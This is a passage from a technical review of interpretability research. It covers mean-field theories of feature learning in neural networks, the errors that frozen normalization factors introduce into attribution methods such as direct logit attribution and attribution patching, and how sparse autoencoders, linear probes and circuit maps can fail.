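The repair that Göring and colleagues propose leaves the neurons independent and changes the weight decay. Their extended theory, MF-ARD, borrows automatic relevance determination from Bayesian statistics and gives each input $j$ its own penalty $\rho_j$ in place of the common value $d/\sigma_w^2$:

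$$\rho_j = \frac{\alpha_0+N/2}{\alpha_0/d + (N/2)\langle w_j^2\rangle},$$

where $\alpha_0$ is a small constant. For the parity networks, an input with weights of the usual random size has a penalty of 35. If its mean squared weight grows to 0.5, the penalty falls to about 2, which lets the weights grow further. This feedback imitates the selection in real training. The extended theory follows the measured transition closely in both position and sharpness, and even reproduces a range in which moderate noise reduces the number of examples needed. It also did well on a task with 18 Gaussian inputs, where the answer was a fourth-degree polynomial of the sum of two of them.

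The same group's ICML 2026 follow-up, *How feature learning breaks the curse of dimensionality in isotropic data*, attributes the plain theory's failure to tracking only averages (first moments) of the weight distribution. For a product of $k$ inputs, kernel methods need on the order of $d^k$ examples, or about 1.5 million here if the constant is 1, while the trained networks made the transition between 100 and 1,000. Göring and colleagues prove that the noise level $\kappa^2$ at which learning begins scales as $1/\sqrt{dk}$ in the plain theory and as $1/\sqrt{k}$ in the extended one, so irrelevant inputs don't make the task harder in the extended theory. The proof in the 2025 paper assumes unlimited data and a small head start for the relevant inputs.

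The extended theory could fit the error well and still have the wrong neurons. The real networks had a fixed, uniform weight decay, so the per-input penalties $\rho_j$ stand in for interactions that the theory leaves out. The theory also keeps the $\Sigma(w)$ term, and by the calculation above it should spread the target across well over a hundred neurons, while the trained network used nine. Separate penalties help only if the task depends on a few individual inputs. If the relevant direction mixed all 35 inputs equally, every $\rho_j$ would be the same. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that their method may work best on sparse tasks.

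### Modular addition

The best-known success of this approach concerns addition on a clock face with $p$ hours, where $p$ is prime. Networks that learn this task often show grokking, where they fit the training examples early but get new examples right only much later, and rather suddenly. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, explain the jump with a mean-field theory of one neuron.

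They do not assume what the neurons will compute. The task has symmetries, since shifting either number shifts the answer by the same amount, and these force the solution into waves around the clock face. Let $w_k$ and $v_k$ be the strengths with which a neuron's weights for the two numbers oscillate at frequency $k$. Each frequency then contributes a separate term to $-\ln p$,

$$S_k = p\left[\frac{|w_k|^2+|v_k|^2}{2} - u\,\Delta^2\,|w_k|^2|v_k|^2\right],\qquad u = \frac{2\sigma_a^2p^2}{N\sigma^4},$$

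where $\sigma^2$ is the noise level, $\sigma_a^2/N$ the variance of an output weight without data, and $\Delta$ the share of the target that the network has not learned. (An additional penalty on very large weights keeps them finite.)

The reward is a product, so a neuron is rewarded only if it responds to the same frequency in both numbers. The reward can exceed the penalty only when the wave is strong, so neurons have two preferred states, one with no wave and one with a strong wave. As the noise falls, the second state becomes as favorable as the first, and some neurons switch to it. These neurons reduce $\Delta$, which lowers the reward for the others and keeps the two states in balance, much as droplets and vapor coexist while water condenses. With $p = 401$ and 1,000 neurons, the theory predicts that this mixed state starts at $\sigma^2 \approx 0.227$ and ends at 0.175, and the remaining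 error falls by 30% in between.

A mean-field theory can describe a network in which some neurons specialize and others don't. Rubin and colleagues work in a limit where each neuron's contribution becomes very small, which may be why assuming that neurons are independent is less harmful there than in the parity networks. The theory also explains why the kernel limit fails at this task. The kernel limit treats all $(p-1)^2$ combinations of frequencies as equally plausible, so it needs on the order of $p^2$ examples, in effect the whole addition table. The theory doesn't predict which frequencies a particular neuron will carry, because the symmetries make them all equally likely.

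Rubin and colleagues' paper does not fully support Dmitry and Lauren's claims that this theory has been experimentally verified to extremely high precision and that it predicts the fraction of the data at which grokking happens. The paper's calculation for modular addition uses the complete table, so there are no held-out examples on which generalization could appear, and "grokking" refers to the sudden drop in $\Delta$. As evidence, Rubin and colleagues point out that the predicted waves agree with the cosine-shaped weights in an earlier study.

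Their direct test used a different task, in which the target was a linear plus a cubic function of one direction in a 150-dimensional input. They trained 200 networks of 700 neurons each and compared how all 140,000 neurons aligned with that direction to the predicted distribution. Below a noise level of about 0.18, new peaks appeared where the theory predicted, made up of neurons that had learned the direction. The match improved as they scaled up the networks and the data together, and was worst near the transition. The networks began to learn the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas in the kernel limit this would take about half a million.

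### Neurons trained one at a time

To test the loop itself, Dmitry and Lauren trained a wide network with one hidden layer on a function of two variables. Each neuron has two input weights, so it can be plotted as a point in a plane, and after training the points formed a cloverleaf. They then froze this network as a background and trained 2,048 new neurons against it, each independently and from its own random start. The new neurons formed the same cloverleaf, and when combined into a network they had a very similar loss to the original. When the background was closer to the kernel limit, the new neurons did not reproduce its shape.

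This is a clean demonstration that neurons can coordinate through an average alone. It is less of a prediction than the modular addition theory because the cloverleaf came from a trained network, not an equation. The shapes were compared by eye. Also, two thousand points fill a plane far more densely than they could the input space of a language model's layer.

### Are there enough neurons?

A reader of the post objected that the method seems to need a large surplus of neurons, enough to cover the whole distribution, but a network in superposition has no neurons to spare. Covering a distribution in $D$ dimensions could take a number of neurons exponential in $D$.

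Dmitry answered that we do not need to cover it. For any one input, the output is a sum of one number from each neuron, and this sum is self-averaging. If a suitable distribution exists and activations are bounded, $N$ neurons drawn from it give the right output to within about $\log(N)/\sqrt N$ on almost all inputs. With a constant of 1, the error is 0.17 for 2,048 neurons and 0.09 for 10,000. As Dmitry says, the hard part is proving that a well-behaved distribution exists.

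The argument works for features that many neurons represent. If nine neurons out of 512 carry the output and each does so by chance, their number would typically vary by three and the output by a third, regardless of how many idle neurons surround them. The argument can still work under superposition, because a feature can share its neurons with other features and still use many of them, as in the sparse denoising networks. But the features then interfere. Dmitry treats them as separate mean-field theories coupled by an interference term, and concedes that a narrow network is "not at all in the usual mean field setting".

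### The same task at different widths

If the theory is right, width can decide whether a feature appears at all. In the cubic task, everything depends on the combination

$$u = \frac{n^2\sigma_a^2}{\sigma^4\,d\,N},$$

where $n$ is the number of examples. Doubling the width while holding the rest fixed halves $u$ and weakens the pull toward the feature. Rubin and colleagues checked this with 600 examples and ensembles of 50 networks. At 2,800 neurons, the distribution of alignments had a single peak and the networks did not find the cubic feature. At 1,400, two small new peaks had appeared. At 700 they were larger, and the test error fell suddenly late in training. The narrower networks learned more than the wider ones. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (2025) extends the question to how the number of examples needed for learning depends on width, input dimension and the scaling of the weights.

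Features therefore stay consistent across widths only if the other settings change with the width. When they do, there is fairly good evidence that mean-field theory predicts the behavior of the network as a whole. Göring and colleagues describe work by Bordelon and Pehlevan on deep linear networks and wide convolutional networks trained to tell two kinds of image apart. In that work, the loss and the similarities between the internal vectors of different inputs developed as a mean-field theory predicted, at several widths. But these similarities give little information about individual features, because two networks can have exactly the same similarities while one is a rotated copy of the other, with every feature in a different direction. How features overlap may also vary between training runs even at a fixed width, as it did in the small models trained on uncorrelated inputs.

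### Deeper networks and ordinary training

Most of these results come from networks with one hidden layer and from Langevin sampling. Dmitry and Lauren reply that the theory has a version for gradient descent, that sampling often finds similar structures, and that the theory extends to any number of layers, though it works best for shallow mechanisms.

Mean-field theory treats the neurons in a layer as interchangeable, which is straightforward with one hidden layer but harder in deeper networks. A weight matrix between two hidden layers connects two sets of neurons that we can relabel separately, and no single distribution over neurons describes it. In *A rigorous framework for the mean field limit of multilayer neural networks*, Nguyen and Pham (2023) found a description that works for these matrices and proved that wide networks of any fixed depth follow it closely under stochastic gradient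 descent.

They also proved that, in this limit, networks with at least four layers can fail to form distinct features. If the starting weights are independent and random and the starting biases are constant, all the weights of a middle layer in common architectures shift by the same amount during training. Nguyen and Pham avoid this by using specially correlated starting weights. In their scaling each layer averages over the previous one, so the result does not carry over to µP or to the networks people train in practice. It does mean that a multilayer theory of feature learning depends heavily on how one takes the limit.

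## What goes wrong when attribution methods freeze the normalization factor?

Attribution methods divide the credit for a model's output among its components, such as attention heads, MLP layers or single neurons. Normalization complicates this because removing one component changes the factor that divides all the others. The usual solution is frozen normalization, which records the factor during an unmodified run and treats it as a constant when calculating one component's contribution. This is a mean-field step because all the components together produce the factor, and freezing it assumes that any one of them is too small to change it.

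### Direct logit attribution

The final residual stream $r$ is the sum of everything the components wrote, and a token's logit is the dot product of the normalized $r$ with that token's column $u$ of the unembedding matrix $W_U$. We can fold the mean subtraction and the learned gains into the weights, so that only the division by the factor $\sigma$ remains. Direct logit attribution (DLA) credits a component $c$ with its own term in the sum:

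$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \frac{c\cdot u}{\sigma(r)} .$$

The true direct effect (DE) is the drop in the logit when we subtract $c$ from the final stream and normalize again:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = \frac{r\cdot u}{\sigma(r)} - \frac{(r-c)\cdot u}{\sigma(r-c)} .$$

Both leave out the component's influence on later layers. Writing $r$ as $c + (r-c)$ and subtracting gives the error of the frozen estimate:

$$\mathrm{DE}(c)-\mathrm{DLA}(c) = (r-c)\cdot u\left[\frac{1}{\sigma(r)}-\frac{1}{\sigma(r-c)}\right].$$

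The error from freezing $\sigma$ is the other components' total contribution to the logit, before division by $\sigma$, times the change in $1/\sigma$. This product does not include the component's own contribution to the logit, so a component with a small effect can have a large error because the other components produce a large logit.

Suppose $c$ is orthogonal to the rest of the stream and a tenth as long. Removing it lowers $\sigma$ by only 0.5%. If the rest contributes 20 to the logit, that contribution rises to 20.1. If DLA credits $c$ with 0.2, the logit therefore falls from 20.2 to 20.1, and the true direct effect is 0.1, half the frozen estimate. (This example and the later ones that name no source are illustrative arithmetic.)

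Freezing the factor often causes less error in the difference between two logits than in a single logit. For tokens $a$ and $b$ we replace $u$ with $u_a - u_b$, so the change in $1/\sigma$ multiplies only the gap between them. If the rest of the stream gives the two tokens logits of 20 and 17, the error in their difference is 0.015 instead of 0.1. If $c$ raises only the first token's logit, the error falls from half of the frozen estimate to 7.5% of it. But the error is smaller only when the gap is small. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, point out that two logits can be 10 or more apart, in which case a 2% change in the factor shifts their difference by at least 0.2.

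### Why many small components don't help

In the example, the relative error doesn't shrink when the stream has more, smaller components. The stream there has 101 orthogonal components of equal length, each contributing 0.2 to the logit. With 10,001 components and the rest still contributing 20, removing one component changes the factor by only 0.005%, but that component also contributes only 0.002. Removing it raises the contribution of the rest by 0.001, so the frozen estimate is again twice the true effect.

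This happens because $k$ such components give a dot product proportional to $k$ and a vector length proportional to $\sqrt k$, so the logit grows as $\sqrt k$ and the last component adds only half as much as the average one. The mean-field assumption that a single component hardly changes the factor is correct here, but the factor divides all the other contributions, so a tiny change in it affects thousands of them at once.

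Alignment between components can make the error much larger. If $c$ has a cosine of 0.1 with the rest of the stream, removing it raises the rest's contribution by 0.3, and the logit goes up by 0.1 even though DLA assigns $c$ a positive effect. With a cosine of −0.05, the normalization factor would not change, so the frozen estimate would be exact.

One advantage of frozen estimates is that they add up to the whole logit, apart from constant terms, while the true direct effects of the 101 components add up to only half of it. DLA is therefore a sensible way to divide up the logit the model produced, but it can be a poor prediction of what happens when we remove a component.

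### Half the effect in GPT-2 Small

Baroni and colleagues compared DLA with the direct effect on the logit of the correct next token for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. DLA's average absolute error was 49% of the average absolute direct effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30 to 66%. In the fine-tuned control, which kept its LayerNorm, the figure was 58%.

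In the model without LayerNorm, the error had to be 0%, because the two formulas are identical when $\sigma$ is a constant. That result is therefore more a check on the calculation than evidence about the model. The 49% error means that single heads in the original GPT-2 Small change the normalization factor enough to matter.

Baroni and colleagues found no consistent proportion between error and effect across samples, which is why they compared averages, so we can't conclude that DLA misjudges every head by half. They also define the direct effect by deleting the head's output, which tends to shorten the stream. If we instead replaced $c$ in the first example with an unrelated vector of the same length, the factor would stay the same, the logit would fall by 0.2, and DLA would be exactly right.

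The use of single logits is a second reason for caution. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes the rest of the logit in the error formula. Rushing and Nanda subtract the average logit to avoid this, but the formulas of Baroni and colleagues omit this step. Some of the 49% may therefore come from an offset that does not affect the model's predictions.

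### Self-repair through normalization

When researchers ablate a component, by deleting its output or replacing it with something uninformative, the model's output often changes by less than the component's direct effect. This is called self-repair, and it looks as if later layers compensate for the ablation. If ablating a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

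Rushing and Nanda show that normalization alone can produce this. Let $S$ be the final normalization factor before the ablation, $S'$ the factor after it, and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ the change in the head's direct effect as measured with the old factor. If no later layer responds, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}.$$

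When the ablation shortens the stream, $S/S'$ is greater than 1 and the first term amplifies the existing logit. For a complete deletion, this is the DLA error formula in another form.

They tested an attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M on a million tokens and looked at the 2% on which its direct effect was largest. Deleting the head's output lowered the normalization factor on all of these tokens. Replacing the output with its average lowered the factor on 98.75% of them, and replacing it with the head's output on unrelated text (resample ablation) lowered it on 90.66%. They suggest that many components push toward the same prediction on such tokens, so the head's output is aligned with the rest of the residual stream, while its replacement usually isn't.

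In Pythia-160M, attention and MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalization follows a head in the last layer. Any self-repair of such a head must therefore come from the normalization factor. Deleting one of these heads sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's direct effect was positive, as in the example with a cosine of 0.1.

The direction of this effect is much better supported than the share of self-repair it explains in general. Across several models, Rushing and Nanda subtracted the changes in later heads and MLP layers from the total self-repair and attributed the remainder to the final LayerNorm. Averaged over many layers, this remainder was about 30% of a head's direct effect. But they had limited each token's share to between 0 and 100%, because the raw ratios were too extreme to average. They warn that the figure could equally mean that the LayerNorm effect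 exceeds the head's direct effect in 30% of cases. Their discussion section also describes it as up to 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

The rest of self-repair involves changes in later layers, including a few MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and stop doing so when the head is ablated. The normalization part doesn't need such changes, and Rushing and Nanda think it is a side effect of how ablations change the length of the residual stream, not something the model learned to do.

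### Attribution patching

DLA covers only the last step of the computation. To include effects through later layers, researchers use activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail. In Neel Nanda's example in *Attribution Patching*, the first prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In the second prompt, Mary gives the bag, so the answer is "John". The researcher copies one activation from the first run into the second and measures how far the logit difference between the two names moves toward "Mary".

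Each activation requires a separate run of the model. Attribution patching approximates all of them from two forward passes and one backward pass, with

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta, \qquad \delta = a_{\text{first}} - a_{\text{second}},$$

where $M$ is the logit difference and the gradient comes from the second run. For every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, Nanda estimates that this is about 30,000 times faster.

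The basic version differentiates through the normalization factor instead of freezing it, which causes a different error. Lengthening a vector does not change its normalized version, so the derivative along the vector is zero, and any part of a patch parallel to the stream adds nothing to the predicted change. Suppose a patch replaces the whole final vector with one of equal length whose cosine similarity with the original is 0.8, and the logit difference goes from −3 to 3. The gradient gives a predicted change of 5.4 instead of 6. Freezing the factor gives exactly 6, because the two vectors have the same length.

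Nanda suggests treating the factor as a constant in such cases, provided that the model doesn't use normalization to compute anything. *RelP* (2025), a variant of attribution patching, freezes the factor to prevent "relevance collapse". Otherwise, multiplying each component of a vector by its gradient and adding up the results gives zero, so most of the credit can disappear at a normalization layer. Freezing the factor preserves the credit.

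In Nanda's experiments on GPT-2 Small, attribution patching worked well for the outputs of heads and badly for the whole residual stream, and LayerNorm seemed a likely cause. Baroni and colleagues tested this by patching the residual stream before each block on 480 prompts of the same kind. For each layer they compared the total error in the model without LayerNorm to that in the fine-tuned control. The average improvement was −0.026, meaning that the errors were very slightly larger without LayerNorm, with a standard deviation of 0.082 between layers. So there was no detectable improvement, and the errors on this task must come mainly from other nonlinearities. (Fine-tuning without LayerNorm could also have made those nonlinearities worse and hidden a real gain, but nothing in the results points to this.)

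Attention is an obvious candidate. Suppose a head chooses between two tokens and the right one's score is 6 lower, so it gets 0.25% of the attention. A patch that raises its score by 8 brings its attention to 88%, but the gradient predicts only 2% because the softmax is so flat at the starting point. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes two classes of failure that make important components look unimportant in this way. Nanda considers such misses worse than false alarms because a researcher can check a false alarm with activation patching.

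Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, also locate the main error downstream. They compared the curvature of a neuron's own activation function with the curvature of the whole path from that neuron to the output. The second was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore add the next term of the Taylor expansion, calculated through the entire network:

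$$\hat\Delta_2 = \nabla_a M\cdot\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta ,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. On name prompts like Nanda's, this lowered the error for the five most important heads in Llama 3.1 8B from 20% to 8% of the range of true effects. Splitting the patch into five steps lowered it to 3.5%. On factual prompts, where they replaced a token with a random one, even five steps left an error of 49%, compared with 53% for plain attribution patching.

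In the 101-component example, only the final normalization comes after the deleted component, so differences between the methods' estimates come from how they handle normalization. The table gives each method's estimate of the effect of deleting one component.

| Method | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Frozen factor | 0.200 |
| Gradient through the factor | 0 |
| Gradient plus second-order term | 0.099 |
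| Actual deletion | 0.100 |

The two first-order estimates are off by the same amount in opposite directions. Adding the second-order term recovers nearly the whole effect, but only if the normalization factor can vary. Freezing the factor makes the final step linear, so its second derivative is zero and the correction would leave the wrong value of 0.2 unchanged.

### Frozen factors in attribution graphs

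Attribution graphs break a model's response to one prompt into features and the connections between them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces each MLP layer's output with a sparse sum of learned features and freezes the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values on the prompt. Every connection between two features is then linear, so a feature's input is exactly the sum of its incoming edges, apart from constant terms, just as the terms in direct logit attribution add up to a logit.

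The substitute model also includes the reconstruction errors as constants, so it reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt. This agreement doesn't show how well the frozen denominators describe the response to a change. Ameisen and colleagues therefore applied the same perturbations to both models and compared the effects in later layers. In an 18-layer model, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies compounded over further layers, where the directions stayed correlated but the magnitudes could be badly wrong. The researchers suspect that the missing denominators cause the magnitude errors.

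The frozen normalization factor is a plausible cause of the mismatch. If a perturbation is orthogonal to the stream and equally long, the next normalization shrinks both to 71% of the size they would have with a frozen factor. The frozen model omits this damping, so its later layers receive a perturbation and a stream that are both too large. Attention cannot explain the mismatch, because the test froze the attention patterns in both models. But the learned features only approximate the MLP layers, and their errors compound too. Freezing the normalization factors in the original model as well would show how much of the error comes from freezing and how much from the learned features.

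The graphs also have no edge for an effect that passes through a denominator, so they would leave out most of what a confidence neuron does. This may be harmless when studying which facts a model combined to reach an answer, but it leaves out the mechanism needed to study how sure the model is.

Later work has kept the convention. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) freezes normalization factors on each prompt, and *DifFRACT* (2026) does the same with LayerNorm denominators in image diffusion models. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds its graphs with the Circuit-Tracer library, which treats normalization terms as constants. Researchers who use such tools may therefore freeze the factor without choosing to.

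### Checking a frozen factor

For direct effects, the error is cheap to calculate, since it requires no further run of the model. Let $\ell_{\text{rest}}$ be the logit, or logit difference, that the other components contribute with the original factor. The size of the error relative to the frozen estimate is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{|\ell_{\text{rest}}|}{|\mathrm{DLA}(c)|}\,\left|1-\frac{\sigma(r)}{\sigma(r-c)}\right| .$$

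In the first example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 even though $\sigma$ changes by only 0.5%, so a small change in $\sigma$ is not enough to justify freezing it. If $\varepsilon$ is above about 0.1, it is safer to report the recalculated effect, although the right cutoff depends on how close together the components we want to rank are. For components that seem unimportant, we should also look at the error itself, without dividing by the DLA, because a search that considers only components with a large frozen effect would never find a confidence neuron.

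For components in earlier layers, we can use the test that Stolfo and colleagues applied to confidence neurons. We run the same ablation twice, first letting all later normalization factors change and then holding them at their original values. If the two runs agree, the frozen estimate is safe for that component on those prompts, at least with respect to normalization. If they disagree, it helps to repeat the test with resample ablation. If the gap then disappears, it probably came from deleting the output and shortening the stream, not from anything the component normally does. Rushing and Nanda recommend either avoiding deletion or freezing LayerNorm during the ablation, and freezing is reasonable in that case.

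Attribution patching needs an additional check for the other nonlinearities. Zhang and Wang divide the absolute value of the second-order term by that of the first-order estimate, and flag a component when the ratio exceeds 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this check flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those flags were correct. It also flagged a head in GPT-2 that attribution patching had ranked 27th and activation patching ranked 7th. The ratio must be computed with the normalization factors free to change, because freezing them also removes their curvature from the second-order term. Activation patching, also with the factors free, can then determine which flagged estimates are wrong.

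## Can mean-field reasoning predict when sparse autoencoders, probes and circuit maps fail?

If crosstalk behaves like independent random noise, its size depends on the width of the layer, the number of features it represents and the number active at once. We can use these numbers to predict how often a tool misreads a feature and how wide a layer the tool needs, but not which features it will confuse, because independent noise affects all features alike.

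Mean-field reasoning predicts some known failures of interpretability tools but not others. Random overlaps between feature directions should produce probes with many false alarms and circuit maps full of meaningless connections, and both occur. But sparse autoencoders also merge related features, even when the feature directions don't overlap.

### How wide a layer a linear probe needs

A linear probe reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation vector with a fixed probe vector. Suppose a layer represents 10,000 features in random directions, and 50 of them are active on each input with strength 1. At width $m$, the crosstalk on any one feature has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{50/m}$. The table describes a probe that points along the feature's own direction and reports the feature when the reading exceeds 0.5. (This example and the later ones that name no source are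 illustrative arithmetic.)

| Width | False alarms on inputs without the feature | Share of reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 28% |
| 2,000 | 0.08% | 87% |
| 4,000 | 0.0004% | 99.9% |

At a width of 1,000, most of the probe's detections are false positives, even though it scores an input with the feature higher than one without it 99.9% of the time. The feature is absent from 99.5% of inputs, so even a low false-positive rate can produce more false positives than true positives. The last row is the least reliable because it depends on the far tail of the distribution, where real crosstalk may not be Gaussian.

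The probe vector can differ from the feature's own direction. In an example from *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the directions for "cat" and "happy" overlap, but each probe is perpendicular to the other feature's direction, so both readings are exact. When there are more features than dimensions, not every probe can be perpendicular to all the other features' directions, so some crosstalk remains.

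The width a layer needs depends on which inputs the probes must handle. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) gives a strict definition from Hänni and colleagues, under which a layer represents its features linearly to within $\varepsilon$ if one set of probes reads every feature with an error below $\varepsilon$ on every input. Shi and colleagues explain that a guarantee for every combination of $k$ active features requires a width nearly quadratic in $k$. The total number of features matters much less. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) requires only that the probes work with high probability for a given set of active features, and proves that a width proportional to $k$ times the logarithm of the number of features is then enough.

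Ignoring constants, 50 active features out of 10,000 require a width of about 460 under Vompa's condition and 2,500 under the strict one. With 200 active features, the widths are 1,800 and 40,000. Mean-field reasoning gives the smaller figure because it leaves out the rare inputs on which all the crosstalk has the same sign. A probe can therefore do well on a test set and still fail on an input chosen to defeat it, and an average over typical inputs would not reveal this weakness.

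Sparse decoding needs a width of only about $k\log(n/k)$ for $n$ features, or roughly 260 and 780 in these two cases, even if it has to work for every combination. It can do this because the active features fully determine the crosstalk. Iterative hard thresholding, a standard method from compressed sensing, repeats the step

$$\hat f \;\leftarrow\; H_k\!\left(\hat f + W^\top(h - W\hat f)\right),$$

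where $\hat f$ is the current estimate of the features and $H_k$ keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each round works out the activation vector that the current estimate would produce and uses the mismatch with the real one to correct the estimate. This removes the crosstalk from features it has already found. Vompa's IHT-SAE is a sparse autoencoder with learned refinement steps, and it recovers features beyond the limit for linear readouts. The noise floor in the table thus limits linear probes, not what the layer contains.

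Nonlinear cleaning also helps networks that compute with features in superposition. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, the construction of Hänni and colleagues stays approximately linear and provably handles circuits with up to about $m^{3/2}$ features in a layer of width $m$. A construction by Adler and Shavit applies a threshold after every stage and reaches nearly $m^2$. At a width of 1,000, these counts are about 32,000 and one million features, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

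### Connections that exist only because features overlap

A circuit map shows which features influence which. To map a whole model rather than a single prompt, researchers calculate a virtual weight between every pair of features in two layers. This weight measures how strongly one feature's direction, after passing through the model's weights, contributes to the readout of the other. Because feature directions overlap, almost every virtual weight is nonzero, even between unrelated features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these accidental connections interference weights.

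They returned to the toy network of Elhage and colleagues and treated it as a circuit that should copy each feature to itself. The virtual weights are then the entries of $W^\top W$. Ideally the diagonal entries are 1 and all others are 0, so any nonzero entry off the diagonal is interference.

With 100 features in 20 dimensions, there are 100 real weights and 9,900 interference weights. By the Welch bound, the typical overlap is at least 0.20. If the interference weights were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.20, about 60 of them would be larger than 0.5, half the size of a real weight. Noise of this size would be a nuisance, but a cutoff would remove most of it.

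Olah and colleagues trained this network twice from different random seeds and plotted the weights of one against those of the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. The team had stopped training early because this better matched the patterns in a real one-layer language model. After full training, the interference weights were more structured but still differed between the networks.

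In Olah and colleagues' second toy model, a cutoff on weight size fails because many real weights were no larger than the interference weights. The circuit is $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(Ax + v)$, where $A$ is a sparse random matrix whose nonzero entries vary in size, and the network must represent 128 features in 16 dimensions. The features form eight blocks, and about a tenth of the possible connections within each block are real, so only about 200 of the 16,384 virtual weights should be nonzero. Olah and colleagues point to the same overlap between real and interference weights in the one-layer language model, for a feature that responds to base64 text (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). In the toy model, however, the overlap did not last when they trained to convergence.

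The problem is much larger at a realistic size. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, random overlaps have a standard deviation of 0.03. If every feature influences ten others with a weight of 0.05, there are 100,000 real weights of that size, but about 5.7 million of the 100 million virtual weights would exceed 0.05 by chance. A mean-field calculation can predict this noise floor from the width alone, so we can use it to determine how strong a connection must be before we should believe it based on its size.

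To do better than a cutoff, one needs another way to recognize real weights. Olah and colleagues consider two principled definitions. One compares a weight with the ideal weight that the circuit would have without superposition. The other deletes the weight and measures how much the loss rises. Both are too expensive for a large model, since ten million features have $10^{14}$ virtual weights. They therefore tested four cheaper filters:

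- the size of the weight
- its average effect on the target feature
- the same effect, with more importance given to large targets
- how often the weight has any effect

To test the filters, the researchers counted a weight as real if deleting it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. The filters looked much more promising when the researchers measured how much of the total loss effect they captured than when they counted how many real weights they found. Scoring by loss effect is sensible because missing one important weight matters more than missing a hundred trivial ones.

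Olah and colleagues call the note "very preliminary" and ask readers to treat it like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. They aren't sure that safety researchers can ignore interference weights, which affect the model's behavior and may be one cause of adversarial examples.

Comparing two seeds works because it averages over frozen disorder, which more data from a single network cannot do. But the overlaps must differ between networks. In the small classifiers trained on correlated inputs, the overlaps were similar across networks, so this test would count much of the interference as real structure. Correlation also changes the size of the weights. In an appendix, Olah and colleagues used two mutually exclusive sets of 100 features. Weights between the sets varied more than weights within a set, so one noise level cannot describe both. The weights between sets also included very large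 negative values, which do little harm because the two sets are never active at once.

### How sparse autoencoders merge related features

Each unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), called a latent, has its own learned direction and is meant to represent one feature. An SAE's L0 is the average number of latents active on an input. The researcher sets it either directly or through a penalty. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows that an L0 below the true number of active features makes the SAE learn the wrong directions.

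Their smallest experiment has five features in 20 dimensions, all at right angles, so there is no crosstalk. Each feature is active on 40% of inputs, which makes the true L0 equal to 2. The first feature tends to appear together with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions correctly. They then initialized an SAE at this correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. The latents for the other four features each mixed in a small amount of the first feature. The amount was negative when the correlations were negative, and there was no mixing when the features were uncorrelated.

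A theory of independent noise would not predict this failure, since the noise here is zero. It also would not predict the sign and pattern of the mixing, which follow the correlations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that in a language model, the latent for French poetry might contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature.

The SAE mixes features because mixing lowers its squared error. In a larger model with 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions and a true L0 of 11, an SAE with an L0 of 5 had an error of 2.73, while one with the correct directions and the same L0 had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by their error at a given L0, which would favor the SAE that mixes features. Too high an L0 also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct, whereas too low an L0 affected all of them. Lowering the L0 from 20 to 11 during training led to the correct features,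 but raising it from 2 to 11 left many wrong.

They also prove, for two features and one latent per input, that the correct directions do not minimize the error. The proof requires only that the features sometimes occur together, as independent features also do. Correlation may therefore not be necessary for mixing, although no mixing appeared without it in the five-feature experiment.

Two related failures, feature absorption and feature hedging, also depend on how features occur together. Feature absorption affects features in a hierarchy, such as "country" and "Canada". Suppose 40% of inputs mention Canada, another 40% mention some other country, and the SAE can use only one latent per input. If it has one latent for "country" and one for "Canada", it must leave out one of the two features whenever Canada appears, which gives an average squared error of 0.4. If the second latent instead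 represents "Canada and country" together, the error is zero. But the "country" latent then no longer activates on Canada, and a researcher who relies on it would conclude that the model does not treat Canada as a country. Feature hedging occurs when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, and correlated features have to share a latent.

Mean-field reasoning helps somewhat here because the correct L0 is the average number of active features, the same $E$ that determines the crosstalk. With a good independent estimate of $E$, we could predict where the autoencoder starts to fail. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead look for this point using the average absolute cosine between pairs of latents, which should be low when each latent represents one feature and rise when several latents contain the same feature. In the toy model, this average was lowest at the true L0. It was also lowest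 near the true L0 in a version with 50 features in 40 dimensions, where the feature directions had to overlap.

For Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, they trained SAEs with 32,768 latents at many settings. The average cosine rose steeply once L0 fell below about 200, and the latents were most useful for detecting known concepts just before this rise. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so they probably contain mixed latents. The measure is better at ruling out a bad L0 than at finding the best one, because some curves are nearly flat over a wide range. At an L0 of 750, some Gemma latents appeared to fire too often and others too rarely, so perhaps no single L0 is right for every latent.

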